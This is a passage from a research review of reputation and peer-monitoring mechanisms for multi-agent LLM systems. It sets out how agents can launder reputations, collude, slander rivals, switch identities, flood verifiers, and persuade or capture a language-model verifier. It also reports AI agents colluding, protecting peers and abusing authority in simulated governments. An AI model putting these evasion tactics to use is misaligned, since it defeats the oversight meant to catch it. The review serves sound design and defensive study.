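Escalation also penalizes honest monitors that are sometimes wrong. Ye and Steinhardt prove that a monitor's EscRepVote score tends to zero if a constant share of its reports is false, however small that share. If every twentieth report is a mistake, RepVote would eventually give the monitor a score of 0.95. Under EscRepVote, its score first drops below the threshold at its 120th report, when 114 of its reports have been right, and by its 140th the score is below the threshold permanently. The more a monitor reports, the sooner this happens, so the rule ends up silencing the most active honest monitors.

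This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but it would in a system that ran for months. A decay factor like the one Li and colleagues used would help, since old mistakes would gradually stop counting. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest another approach in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They simulated a market in which language-model sellers exaggerate their products and the platform sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. A flat penalty for each complaint also hurt honest sellers. When the platform instead penalised only complaints above roughly the rate an honest seller would get by accident, honest sellers lost nothing.

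A similar allowance for monitors might ignore rejected reports as long as they made up less than 5% of the total. But a launderer could then file false reports without penalty by staying just under that limit. The designer has to decide how many false reports to tolerate from attackers in order to keep honest monitors active, and EscRepVote tolerates almost none.

### What the simulations found

Ye and Steinhardt score each mechanism by comparing two rates during a run. The true positive rate is the share of rule-breaking agents removed so far, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant agents removed so far. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate, round by round, gives a curve that starts at zero. The *normalized AUC* is the area under this curve divided by the area random removal would give over the same range of false positive rates. Random removal therefore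 scores 1, and higher scores are better.

A mechanism that removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents at a steady pace scores 3, as does one that steadily removes only 3% of violators and 1% of compliant agents. The score measures how selective a mechanism is but not how many agents it removes, so it favours cautious mechanisms. In some settings, EscRepVote removed bad agents more slowly than its rivals.

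The table gives the normalized AUC in each setting, with the best result in bold. The last column gives the number of verifier tokens (the units of text a model processes) EscRepVote uses relative to Checked.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote | EscRepVote's verifier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** | 0.76 |
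| | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 0.96 |
| | Given a hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** | 0.70 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Chatbot | Finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** | 0.63 |
| | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 | 0.96 |
| | Given a hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 | 0.93 |
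| | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 | 0.75 |
| Fishing | Finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 | 1.06 |
| | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** | 1.40 |
| | Given a hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 | 0.69 |

Naive did worse than random removal in five of the 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt write that Checked beat Naive in all 12, but the two have the same rounded figure, 0.92, for fishing agents told to abuse reports.

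EscRepVote came first in four settings, second in seven and third in one. Backfire came first in five, and its average score over the 12 settings was slightly higher, at 3.03 against 2.76. All five of Backfire's wins were in settings where the bad agents' prompts pointed them towards abusing the enforcement system. Those agents file so many false reports that a rejected report is a good sign that the monitor that filed it is bad, so removing that monitor works well. Among chatbots told to abuse reports, Backfire scored 6.83 and EscRepVote 1.83. Under EscRepVote, a false report never removes the monitor that filed it, so that monitor stays at least until another agent reports it for breaking a rule.

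Against finetuned chatbots, however, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result in the table. EscRepVote's lowest score was 1.77, so it is the safer choice for a designer who does not know what kind of bad agent to expect. A designer who is sure of facing deliberate saboteurs would do better with Backfire.

Checked performed best in the social media and chatbot environments when the bad agents were told only to win. Those agents filed relatively few false reports in these cases, so there was little abuse for reputations to filter out.

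Small gaps in the table mean little. In a separate test of different values of $k$, Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote with $k=3$ on four seeds, and it scored 3.40 against finetuned agents in the social media environment, compared with 2.76 on eight seeds. The difference between 3.25 and 3.38 that puts EscRepVote third in one setting is much smaller than that. In the same test, $k=3$ was best in six of nine settings and $k=1$ in none. EscRepVote beat RepVote in ten of 12 settings, but the simulations do not show whether it did so because penalties for false reports were larger from the start or because they kept rising, since penalties still escalate when $k=1$ and none of the five mechanisms uses a fixed penalty.

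EscRepVote used the verifier 4% to 37% less than Checked did in eight settings and up to 71% more in the other four. Ye and Steinhardt do not explain the increases, but agents that survive longer can also keep filing reports for longer.

### The verifier's decisive power

In RepVote and EscRepVote, a monitor's reputation determines the weight of its reports, and these weights determine which agents the verifier checks. The verifier, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, then gives the verdict. It is privileged because monitors cannot remove an agent that it clears, however high their reputation.

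The verifier's weakness shows in the results for Checked, which did no better than random removal when fishing agents were told to abuse reports. The verifier must therefore have convicted about as large a share of the compliant agents as of the violators. EscRepVote scored 2.23 with the same verifier. Most of that score probably came from keeping repeated false reports away from the verifier, which would eventually have accepted one.

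The verifier also controls the reputations, since only its verdicts change them. Suppose the monitor with four confirmed reports notices a new kind of violation that the verifier does not recognise. It files two true reports, the verifier rejects both, and the monitor's reputation falls to 0.38, just as it would if the reports were false. The system then gives less weight to reports from the one monitor that noticed the problem, and only an audit of the verifier would reveal the mistake.

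Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could also target the verifier and that their experiments do not cover this. The verifier's prompt includes the monitor's stated reason, so a malicious monitor can write whatever it thinks will persuade a small model.

### Agents that know the rules

The agents in these simulations had little reason to launder their reputations, because the reporting instructions did not mention reputations, only that a report might get its target banned. Each round, agents saw a list of banned agents, but not who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had rejected. The experiments therefore show that the mechanisms can filter out false reports from agents that don't adapt to them. It remains untested whether escalating penalties would deter an agent that knew about them, or teach it to save its false reports for its most important rivals.

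The mathematical results don't settle this either. Most of them assume a stationary strategy, in which a monitor files the same share of false reports whatever its current reputation. The limit of nine in 300 holds for any order of reports, but it assumes one monitor acting alone and a verifier that never errs. Older work on reputation assumed that participants choose their reports strategically. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) uses the cost of building a reputation for honesty to limit the share of false reports in any equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But such results assume rational participants, and Ye and Steinhardt argue that language models do not fit that assumption.

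Collusion weakens escalation in particular, because each monitor's penalties start at the lowest step. If ten monitors share the 300 reports equally, each can file two false reports and stay above the threshold, for a total of 20 instead of nine. If 42 monitors file seven reports each, they can file 42 false reports in total, the same as under the fixed penalty. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few finetuned agents try to recruit others to report a third party, but they did not test an organised group.

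The simulations also treat agents as either good or bad. The judge counts an agent as a violator if it clearly breaks a rule even once in 15 rounds, and permanent removal is the only sanction. Removing an advertiser that exaggerated one claim and then behaved well would therefore count as correct. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspensions or limits on how often an agent may act instead, which would make a wrong verdict less harmful but also give agents less reason to obey the rules.

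## What verification powers are trusted agents given?

In Ye and Steinhardt's designs, a monitor with a good record can start a check but cannot judge the report or remove the accused agent. Other designs let trusted agents do more, and together they grant four kinds of power.

| Power | What a mistake costs | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a check | A wasted check, or a violation that nobody examines | Someone can ask for the check later, but the violation may do harm in the meantime |
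| Judging a report | An innocent agent found guilty or a guilty one cleared, and lost reputation for monitors that were right | A second verifier can rehear the case if the evidence survives |
| Imposing a sanction | Lost work, money or access for an innocent agent | The system can lift a suspension or refund a deposit, but it can't give back lost time |
| Admitting other agents to a trusted role | Every bad verdict the new verifier goes on to give | The system can withdraw the role, but someone has to recheck the old verdicts |

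Most of these designs are for marketplaces and shared knowledge bases, where agents assess each other's work more often than they accuse each other of misconduct.

### Starting a check

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol that grants powers by tier to agents that write and review a shared knowledge base. Every agent starts in Tier 0, where it can submit items but not review them. It enters Tier 1 and may review once it has had enough interactions and its Beta score passes a first threshold. It enters Tier 2 when its score passes a higher threshold, and may then also dispute items that others have accepted and sit on the panels that hear disputes. Johnson leaves both thresholds to whoever runs the system.

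By default, the protocol accepts a new item if no agent in Tier 1 or 2 objects within a few hours. One objection sends the item to a vote. Failing to object to a bad item is worse than objecting to a good one, since the bad item is accepted while the good one only goes to a vote. If five reviewers look at a bad item independently and each catches 30% of bad items, all five will miss it about 17% of the time. That figure would probably be higher if the reviewers were built on the same model.

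Only Tier 2 agents may dispute an accepted item, and the panel needs more reviewers and a stronger vote than the original decision did. An agent loses reputation if its dispute fails, and it may file only a limited number of disputes in a given period. These rules make it harder to harass a contributor with repeated disputes, but they also prevent newcomers from disputing real errors they find.

As an exception, any agent may file an urgent report about illegal content, leaked personal data or other immediate harms. A reviewer with a special moderation badge quickly assesses the item and can hide it, and a full panel then decides whether to restore it. Letting any agent request this is fairly safe because hiding is easy to reverse and an agent loses more reputation for an unfounded urgent report than for a failed dispute.

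A check can also start without a report. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a marketplace in which agents report how well their dealings with other agents went. Each period, the marketplace operator would audit a random 1–5% of the pairings between agents. With hourly periods, an agent that lied about one partner would go 20 to 100 hours on average before its first audit. This is slow, but because the audits are random, monitors can't steer them away from their allies.

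### Judging a report

When an item in Johnson's protocol goes to a vote, the reviewers may first discuss it. Each then votes $v_i = +1$, $0$ or $-1$, and the system hides the votes until voting closes. The total is

$$V = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ mixes the reviewer's Beta score with its EigenTrust value, between a floor and a ceiling. Among 100 agents, EigenTrust values average only 0.01, so the Beta score will usually dominate unless the designer rescales them.

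In the simulation, Johnson set the protocol to accept an item if $V$ was at least 0.6 and at least three reviewers had voted, and to reject it if $V$ was −0.3 or lower. Under the full protocol, anything in between goes to an arbiter. Suppose five reviewers each have a weight of 0.5. A 3–2 vote in favour gives 0.5 and sends the item to the arbiter, while a 3–2 vote against gives −0.5 and rejects it, so the protocol rejects items more readily than it accepts them.

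But $V$ is a sum, not an average, so the thresholds become easier to pass as more agents vote. With 20 such reviewers, an 11–9 split gives 1.0 and accepts the item, although a smaller share of the reviewers supports it. Any agent in Tier 1 or 2 may join any vote, so a group could avoid arbitration by having many of its members vote.

The arbiter is a Tier 2 agent with another special badge, or a panel of such agents. It rules on the conduct of the review: whether the discussion was fair, whether the reviewers dealt with all the arguments, and whether there are signs of coordination. Its decision is binding, but if someone contests it, the system freezes the item until a human looks at it. It is unclear how the arbiter would settle an ordinary close vote, because if the discussion was fair and the reviewers simply disagreed, these checks give it no basis for deciding whether to accept the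 item.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BLOCKS*, give the judges reputations of their own. In their system, providers supply information to language models and validators score its quality from 0 to 1. After each round, a validator's reputation $R$ changes to

$$R \leftarrow \alpha(1-d) + (1-\alpha)R$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of change and $d$ measures disagreement. To get $d$, the system averages the gaps between the validator's score and those of the other validators, gives the more reputable ones more weight, and divides by the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

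Because of that division, if ten equally reputable validators give the same score and one gives a different score, the dissenter's $d$ is 1, the maximum, whether it disagreed by 0.9 or by 0.01. If this keeps happening, its reputation falls to zero, whether it is lying or is the only validator to recognise an attack.

BLOCKS also has an official validator, a trusted service that uses a lightweight model to set a threshold for each case. The system labels any participant whose result falls outside the threshold as malicious and penalises it immediately. In tests on a simulated network with eight honest participants and three malicious ones, the reputations of the malicious participants fell to zero whether they promoted themselves, colluded or slandered others.

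The agreement formula alone would probably not have produced this result. Three colluders who always opposed eight honest validators would still agree with each other, so their reputations would level off at about 0.2. The official validator's penalties therefore probably contributed to it. The tests did not cover an official validator that was itself wrong or hostile.

A judge may need to be stricter when more is at stake. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) ranks verification methods by how informative they are and how hard they are to manipulate. Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, ranks lowest, then automated tests, then review by experts who try to break the work. Each entry in an agent's record includes the strength of the check behind it, and a "policy engine" requires stronger checks when risk or uncertainty is higher.

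In Chishti and colleagues' example, a client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One candidate has succeeded at 92% of 500 debugging tasks, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security tasks. The other has done far less debugging but succeeded at 85% of 30 security audits, all checked by experts. The policy engine ranks the second candidate higher and may reject the first or require a larger deposit from it. For high-stakes work, they would also assign verifiers at random, so that an agent can't arrange for a colluding verifier to approve its work. They propose all this without experiments and leave open how to measure the strength of a check.

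Adding a stronger judge can also make decisions worse. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tests reviewers that can overturn another agent's decision, using two models and two artificial domains. The reviewers corrected some wrong decisions but also changed some right ones to wrong, and no single rule for when they could intervene was best in every setting. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of actions stopped one of the models from spoiling right decisions, but that model then also skipped useful interventions.

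Whether a reviewer improves accuracy depends heavily on how often the first decision is right. If it is right 90% of the time, a reviewer that corrects half of the wrong decisions adds five percentage points of accuracy. But if the reviewer also overturns 6% of the right decisions, it loses 5.4 points, so accuracy falls by 0.4 points overall.

### Do reputation requirements improve the verdicts?

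Johnson simulated the voting part of the protocol with 100 agents, which were simple programs, not language models. In the moderate scenario, 40% of the agents voted honestly, and in the harsh one, 25% did. The others approved everything, copied the most reputable voter, malfunctioned, or manipulated votes, for example by building trust and then exploiting it. Each run had 1,000 items, half of them good, and each item had five reviewers. The table gives the percentage of accepted items that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

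| Who decides | Moderate scenario | Harsh scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with a high reputation | 69.0 | 62.1 |
| Equal majority vote | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| Full protocol | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Full protocol with visible votes | 74.4 | 72.1 |

Weighting votes by reputation improved accuracy by about three percentage points in the moderate scenario and seven in the harsh one. Hiding the votes had a larger effect, because it stopped some agents from copying the most reputable voter. Letting one reputable agent decide everything was the worst option, accepting more bad items and rejecting more good ones than an equal vote did. This is evidence against letting one agent judge alone, although a good reputation in this simulation mostly meant that an agent had agreed with the majority.

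The discussion phase made no significant difference, but Johnson modelled it only as an increase in the participating agents' accuracy. The simulation left out arbitration and acceptance by silence. When Johnson replayed ratings from X's Community Notes, where people rate corrections to posts, weighted votes matched the platform's decisions about as often as equal votes did.

### Imposing a sanction

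No agent in Johnson's protocol can sanction another directly. A central program carries out every change, and the penalties start with warnings and rise to limits on activity, loss of privileges, and finally a ban. Many agents remember nothing from one task to the next, so a warning may have no effect on them, and the program has to enforce the restrictions itself.

The protocol also tries to distinguish malfunctioning agents from malicious ones. If an agent's errors look random, the system quarantines it, which lowers its voting weight and moves its contributions to the back of the queue but doesn't count as a violation. If its errors lean consistently one way, the system treats it as an adversary. An attacker could add random errors to get the milder treatment, but quarantine is temporary, and an agent that nobody repairs in time faces the ordinary penalties.

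These sanctions are untested. Johnson reports that none was triggered in the simulation, yet the results list 3.3% of honest and malfunctioning agents as wrongly sanctioned in the moderate scenario and 6.8% in the harsh one. The same figures appear with sanctions switched off, so they can't be real error rates.

In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), authorised regulators compare an agent's signed records with the rules and send the outcome to a program on a shared ledger. The program can take the agent's deposit and revoke its permissions. It prevents tampering by checking that the evidence matches the stored records, but it cannot check whether the regulators interpreted the evidence correctly.

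Their system also acts on forecasts. If a model puts an agent's risk of malicious behaviour above 0.7, the program can restrict that agent's future tasks before the agent has broken any rule. Hu and colleagues tested detection in a laboratory, on agents running Qwen3-8B. Their average F1 score across six kinds of attack, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 15% higher than that of R-Judge, an earlier method that uses a language model as judge. An F1 score doesn't show how many innocent agents the forecasts would restrict. In 99% of cases, the system wrote a full batch of records to the ledger in under a third of a second, so a wrong restriction could take effect before anyone could appeal.

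*AgentCity* (2026) proposes an Override Panel that can freeze and unfreeze an agent economy's operations. Freezing is a useful first step because it limits the damage while someone examines the evidence. But the panel can also order sanctions and amend the constitution, so it can change the rules that are supposed to constrain it. Sanctions fall on the agent's human owner, who can lose a deposit. This is meant to connect the agents to existing human institutions.

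The number of agents that must act together to impose a sanction matters more than the number that hold the power to impose it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) points out that adding an agent may only create another independent holder of the same power. Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of being malicious. If either of two holders can remove agents alone, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one holder is malicious and able to abuse the power. If both must agree, the chance that both are malicious is 0.25%, but either one can then block a justified removal.

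### Earning, receiving or buying the role

Agents can get a trusted role by building a record, being assigned it by an operator or paying a deposit, and each route keeps out different agents.

Under Johnson's protocol, a newcomer's items go into a separate queue for extra scrutiny. The newcomer gains reputation when reviewers accept its items, so the existing reviewers largely decide who joins them. They also judge the newcomer on its writing, which may be a poor guide to how well it reviews. Once it can vote, it gains reputation by voting with the winning side, which disadvantages an agent that is often right when the majority is wrong. Johnson concedes that the protocol also disadvantages an agent whose owner can't afford to run it often, because more activity earns more reputation.

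Inactive agents, by contrast, lose little, because the protocol shrinks their counts of good and bad outcomes at the same rate. At Johnson's decay rate, an agent with 90 good outcomes and ten bad ones would have about 33 and four after 100 idle rounds, and its score would still be 0.9. A few bad outcomes would then lower the score faster than before, but the agent wouldn't lose its tier through inactivity alone.

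When an operator grants the role, a newcomer can have full powers from its first day. The official validator in BLOCKS gets its position this way, as do EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers and the regulators described by Hu and colleagues. The operator can also withdraw the role quickly, but agents it doesn't know or doesn't like can't get the role, however good they are. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests a more open version, in which reputable third parties sign credentials for specific skills, such as translating legal documents. A newcomer can then bring evidence from elsewhere, but whoever issues the credentials, rather than the operator, decides which agents get in.

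AgentCity would require a deposit from every agent at registration. A deposit requirement lets in anyone with enough money, and paying it shows that an agent has something to lose, not that it judges well. The deposit also has to be large to deter a corrupt verifier. If a false verdict is worth $1,000 to the verifier and carries a 10% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit must exceed $10,000. That would exclude many honest agents but not a rich attacker.

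Some proposals combine these routes. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could pay larger deposits, start with isolated low-risk tasks or prove themselves in demonstrations, though they leave the right mix to future experiments. In the marketplace proposed by Krishanamachari and Rajesh, agents get extra weight if they have paid a deposit, verified their identity or run on hardware that can prove what software it is running. Newcomers that meet none of these conditions start with little influence, which grows over several periods.

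The ranking algorithm AgentRank-UC gives each agent one score for how often others use it and another for how well it performs. It computes usage scores with the same kind of calculation as EigenTrust, but gives every agent a starting share, not just a few pre-trusted ones. If the starting shares make up 15% of the total and 100 agents split them equally, a newcomer's usage score never falls below 0.0015, compared with an average of 0.01. The algorithm computes performance scores the same way, then raises each score to a power and multiplies the two results to get the final ranking.

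In a simulation with 100 agents, a skilled newcomer rose in the ranking gradually when all agents had equal starting shares and faster when it had a larger share. Krishanamachari and Rajesh also simulated a group of five to ten mediocre agents that kept using each other. The group received 11–12% of the total rank under AgentRank-UC, 14–17% in a ranking by usage alone and 8–9% in a ranking by performance alone, so counting usage helped the colluders. Collusion was also harder in the simulation than it would be for real attackers, because the simulation drew the outcomes of the colluders' dealings from their true abilities and did not let them lie about each other's performance. The simulations did not test audits, gradual influence for newcomers or extra weight for agents with deposits.

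Public blockchains already host a reputation system for agents with almost no entry requirements. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard with separate registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work. More than 170,000 agents had registered by May 2026. Anyone may rate an agent except the parties that control it, and creating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated Sybil activity. They found no confirmed deployment of the registry for independent checks.

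## How can agents win a trusted position dishonestly and misuse it?

An agent can fake the record that earns it a trusted role, or take over an agent that already has one. Most of what researchers know about faked records comes from older systems such as file-sharing networks and online marketplaces. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, sort attacks by their effect on reputations. An attacker may raise its own reputation, repair it after misbehaving, lower someone else's, work with accomplices to combine these tactics, or stop the system from computing reputations at all. They assume that attackers are insiders with valid accounts, so access controls don't keep them out.

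### Attacks on reputation

The attack that takes the most patience is to build a good record and then misuse the trust it brings. The survey calls agents that do this "traitors". Whether betrayal is profitable depends on how long the agent's owner expects to benefit from its standing. If a trusted role brings in $10 a month and the owner expects to keep it for a year, a betrayal has to be worth more than $120. But if the owner is about to replace the agent anyway, its standing is worth almost nothing.

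Other agents cannot predict a betrayal from a traitor's record, because the traitor's earlier good conduct was real. Once the traitor misbehaves, its record changes suddenly, and giving recent misconduct extra weight helps the system react faster. However, Hoffman and colleagues point out that if false reports get through, attackers can use the same sensitivity to shut out honest agents. CORE, a 2002 system for wireless networks, instead gave older observations more weight so that a brief fault would not ruin an honest device's reputation, but this rule would also protect a traitor. Reputation laundering is a gradual version of the traitor's attack, in which the agent keeps building its reputation while misusing it.

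An attacker can also praise itself through other identities, which usually takes less effort than doing good work. The identities may have real dealings with each other, so proof that a transaction took place doesn't expose them. Researchers have seen this in Maze, a file-sharing network. In peer monitoring, one identity could commit minor violations for another to report. The verifier would rightly confirm these reports, but the resulting reputation would be worthless. The evidence is in the pattern of dealings, such as a monitor that keeps catching the same few newcomers or a group that deals almost only with each other. Finding the largest such group in a big network is computationally hard, so investigators rely on rules of thumb. Colluders can also hide by sometimes dealing honestly with outsiders.

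Slander, or false reporting, removes competitors, as Ye and Steinhardt's advertisers showed. It can also lower the reputation of monitors that reported the attacker, so that their reports count for less. If a verifier checks the reports, slander leaves a record of rejected ones. Without a verifier, a group that slanders one victim but otherwise behaves well looks much like honest monitors that have found one bad agent. Some marketplaces avoid slander by counting only positive feedback, but peer monitoring can't do this because its reports are accusations.

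In *whitewashing*, also called the "change of identities" problem (Such, 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*), an agent abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Harsher penalties make this more attractive. Under EscRepVote, one false report drops a newcomer's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to recover, while a new identity would start at 0.67 again. An attacker needs 270 true reports to offset nine false ones under a single identity, but none if it files each false report under a new identity. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations had a fixed set of agents, so they didn't test whitewashing.

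The usual sign of whitewashing is that one identity goes quiet just after losing its standing and a similar one appears. But a similar style is weak evidence in a group of clones, because they all write alike. Many systems therefore start every newcomer with little or no reputation, which removes the benefit of returning under a new identity but also holds back honest newcomers.

Coordinated attackers can combine all of these methods. In an oscillation attack, one team misbehaves while another behaves well and props up the first team's reputation. Once the first team's reputation is too low to be useful, the teams swap roles so that the first can rebuild. Two attackers may never deal with each other, so a search for tightly linked groups can miss them. They may still leave indirect evidence, such as one repeatedly accusing agents that have reported the other.

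A group can also file so many reports that the verifier can't keep up. In peer monitoring, a rule-breaker has a selfish reason to flood the queue, because a verifier busy with other reports won't get to the one about the rule-breaker. Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, attribute such denial-of-service attacks to malicious attackers who aren't acting rationally.

### Why symmetric rules cannot stop Sybil attacks

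A reputation rule is *symmetric* if renaming the agents doesn't change their scores. An agent's score then depends only on the pattern of ratings, and no agent has a special position. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that every symmetric rule is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, except trivial rules such as giving everyone the same score.

Suppose forty agents have rated each other, and agent A has the highest score. An attacker creates forty new identities and has them rate each other in exactly the same pattern. The record now has two halves that differ only in the agents' names. A symmetric scoring rule ignores names, so it must give A's double the same score as A. Under any such rule, the attacker therefore controls an agent that ties for first place. The attacker only needs to be able to see the ratings and create identities freely.

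AgentRank-UC is symmetric when it gives every agent an equal starting share, so an attacker that creates forty identities gets forty starting shares.

An asymmetric rule measures trust from a chosen starting point. In EigenTrust, trust starts with the pre-trusted peers and spreads through their ratings. If no agent in the original half trusts anyone in the copied half, no trust reaches the copies, so they all score zero.

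Another method, which Traupman credits to Feldman and colleagues, uses maximum flow. The system treats trust like water in pipes, and an agent's reputation is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting point. Suppose A is the starting point and fully trusts B and C, while B trusts a malicious agent M up to 2 units and C trusts M up to 1. However many identities M creates behind itself, no more than 3 units can reach any of them. But a system that measures each identity separately could give 3 units to each of a hundred identities. If it uses these scores as voting weights, it must make all the identities share a total of 3 units.

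These rules work only if the agents trusted at the start are honest and other honest agents seldom extend trust to attackers. Hoffman and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over a pre-trusted peer can do serious damage before anyone notices. They suggest auditing such peers and never trusting them absolutely. Asymmetric rules also leave out honest agents that no trusted agent knows yet.

RepVote is also asymmetric, because the verifier's verdicts determine every reputation. An attacker would gain nothing by copying the pattern of reports, since it can't copy the verdicts. But asymmetry is not sufficient for resisting Sybil attacks, though it is necessary. RepVote gives each new identity enough reputation to trigger a check, so it remains vulnerable to the disposable identities described above.

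How much protection is possible also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Seuken and Parkes showed in 2011 that reputation rules meeting three requirements cannot prevent the most profitable kind of Sybil attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* finds that this impossibility result does not hold under stricter definitions of what the attacker gains, and proposes minimal requirements for resisting such attacks. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe a trade-off between making a decentralised reputation system widely applicable, free of trusted parties and resistant to Sybil attacks. They aim to tolerate Sybil attacks instead of preventing them entirely.

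### Manipulation in the ERC-8004 registry

The ERC-8004 registry is an example of a system with cheap identities and no trusted starting point. Xiong and colleagues collected 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback records from the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

Most of the registered identities were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. Reserving an identity in advance is legitimate, but it makes the number of registrations a poor measure of how many agents are working. Reviewers need a blockchain wallet but don't have to register.

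The registry's built-in summary is the plain average of an agent's feedback, and a single record can contain almost any number, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. One record with a value of about −155,000 would have lowered its score to zero.

Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would stop that attack but not slower ones. If an agent has $n$ ratings averaging $m$, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise its average to a target $\tau$ is

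$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau} \right\rceil$$

An agent whose two ratings average 85 can raise its average to 90 with one more rating of 100. Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect rating was enough for the median agent on each blockchain, and that five were enough for 68–88% of agents. Even the most-rated agent would fall below 90 after 171 ratings of zero, which would cost about 46 cents in total at Base's median cost of $0.0027 per rating.

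The registry also doesn't limit how often one reviewer may rate the same agent. On Base, one reviewer submitted 1,181 records about a single agent. If 20 other reviewers had submitted one each, the repeat reviewer would still have controlled 98% of the average. Counting each reviewer once would prevent this, but the reviewer could get around that limit by opening more wallets.

Xiong and colleagues identified probable Sybil groups by tracing which wallets received their first funds from the same source. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one then became inactive. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder wrote 90 records about just three agents. Shared funding alone is weaker evidence, because unrelated customers of a currency exchange can also have a common funder, but the repeated behaviour makes coordination much more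 likely in these two cases.

Few reviewers could show that they had used the agents they rated. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind agents use to buy services.

When Xiong and colleagues removed the suspicious feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no feedback left. Among affected agents that still had some, the suspicious feedback had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by nine on BNB Smart Chain. The largest group on BNB Smart Chain gave most agents a routine score of 70, so the lower scores there may not have been slander.

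The standard's designers never intended the plain average to serve as a trust score. They expected other services to assess the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist. The sums at stake were also small. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received 70 cents, and the study did not try to show that false scores lost anyone money. Still, this evidence comes from a public system in which real parties chose how to behave, whereas most tests of attacks on language-model agents are simulations.

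### How a verifier can be captured

A sound reputation formula offers little protection if an attacker can influence the verifier. A corrupt verifier may clear an agent in return for a bribe, which could be money, work, a good rating or a favourable verdict in another case. An investigator would look for a verifier whose verdicts favour one group and who later receives favours from that group.

An attacker can also persuade a language-model verifier through text it reads, such as the monitor's stated reason in Ye and Steinhardt's system. A deposit can deter bribery but doesn't protect against persuasion, because a persuaded verifier gives a wrong verdict by mistake. An auditor could test for persuasion by giving the verifier the same evidence without the monitor's stated reason and comparing the verdicts.

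A verifier drawn from the group it judges may share that group's interests. It may run on the same model as its peers, have the same owner, or expect them to judge it later. The disputed experiments led by Dawn Song suggest that models may also protect peers without a deal to protect each other.

Even without bribes, an honest verifier can come under pressure if its reputation depends on the agents it judges. Suppose a verifier judges 20 guilty agents, each of which then rates the verdict. Twelve belong to one group, whose members give good ratings only for acquittals. The other eight rate honestly. A verifier that convicts everyone gets eight good ratings and 12 bad ones, for a Beta score of 0.41. One that clears the group and convicts the rest gets 20 good ratings and a score of 0.95. If the role requires a score of at least 0.5, the system will replace the honest verifier and keep the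 one that favors the group.

### Authority and corruption in simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) tested what language models do when they have authority. Their agents played government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, in simulations built with the Concordia framework. Each agent had its own goals, powers and limits. Another program, the Game Master, passed messages between the agents and determined the results of their actions. It was instructed not to introduce corruption itself.

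The researchers compared three ways of organising authority, which they called communist, socialist and federal. These are simplified scenarios, not models of real countries. They differ in how much they concentrate executive power, how oversight works and how they coordinate the economy. The socialist version spreads authority widely and relies on collective oversight.

A separate language model read the transcripts in segments and marked any rule-breaking. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one clear case of "core corruption", meaning direct abuse of authority or an exchange of favours or money.

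| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
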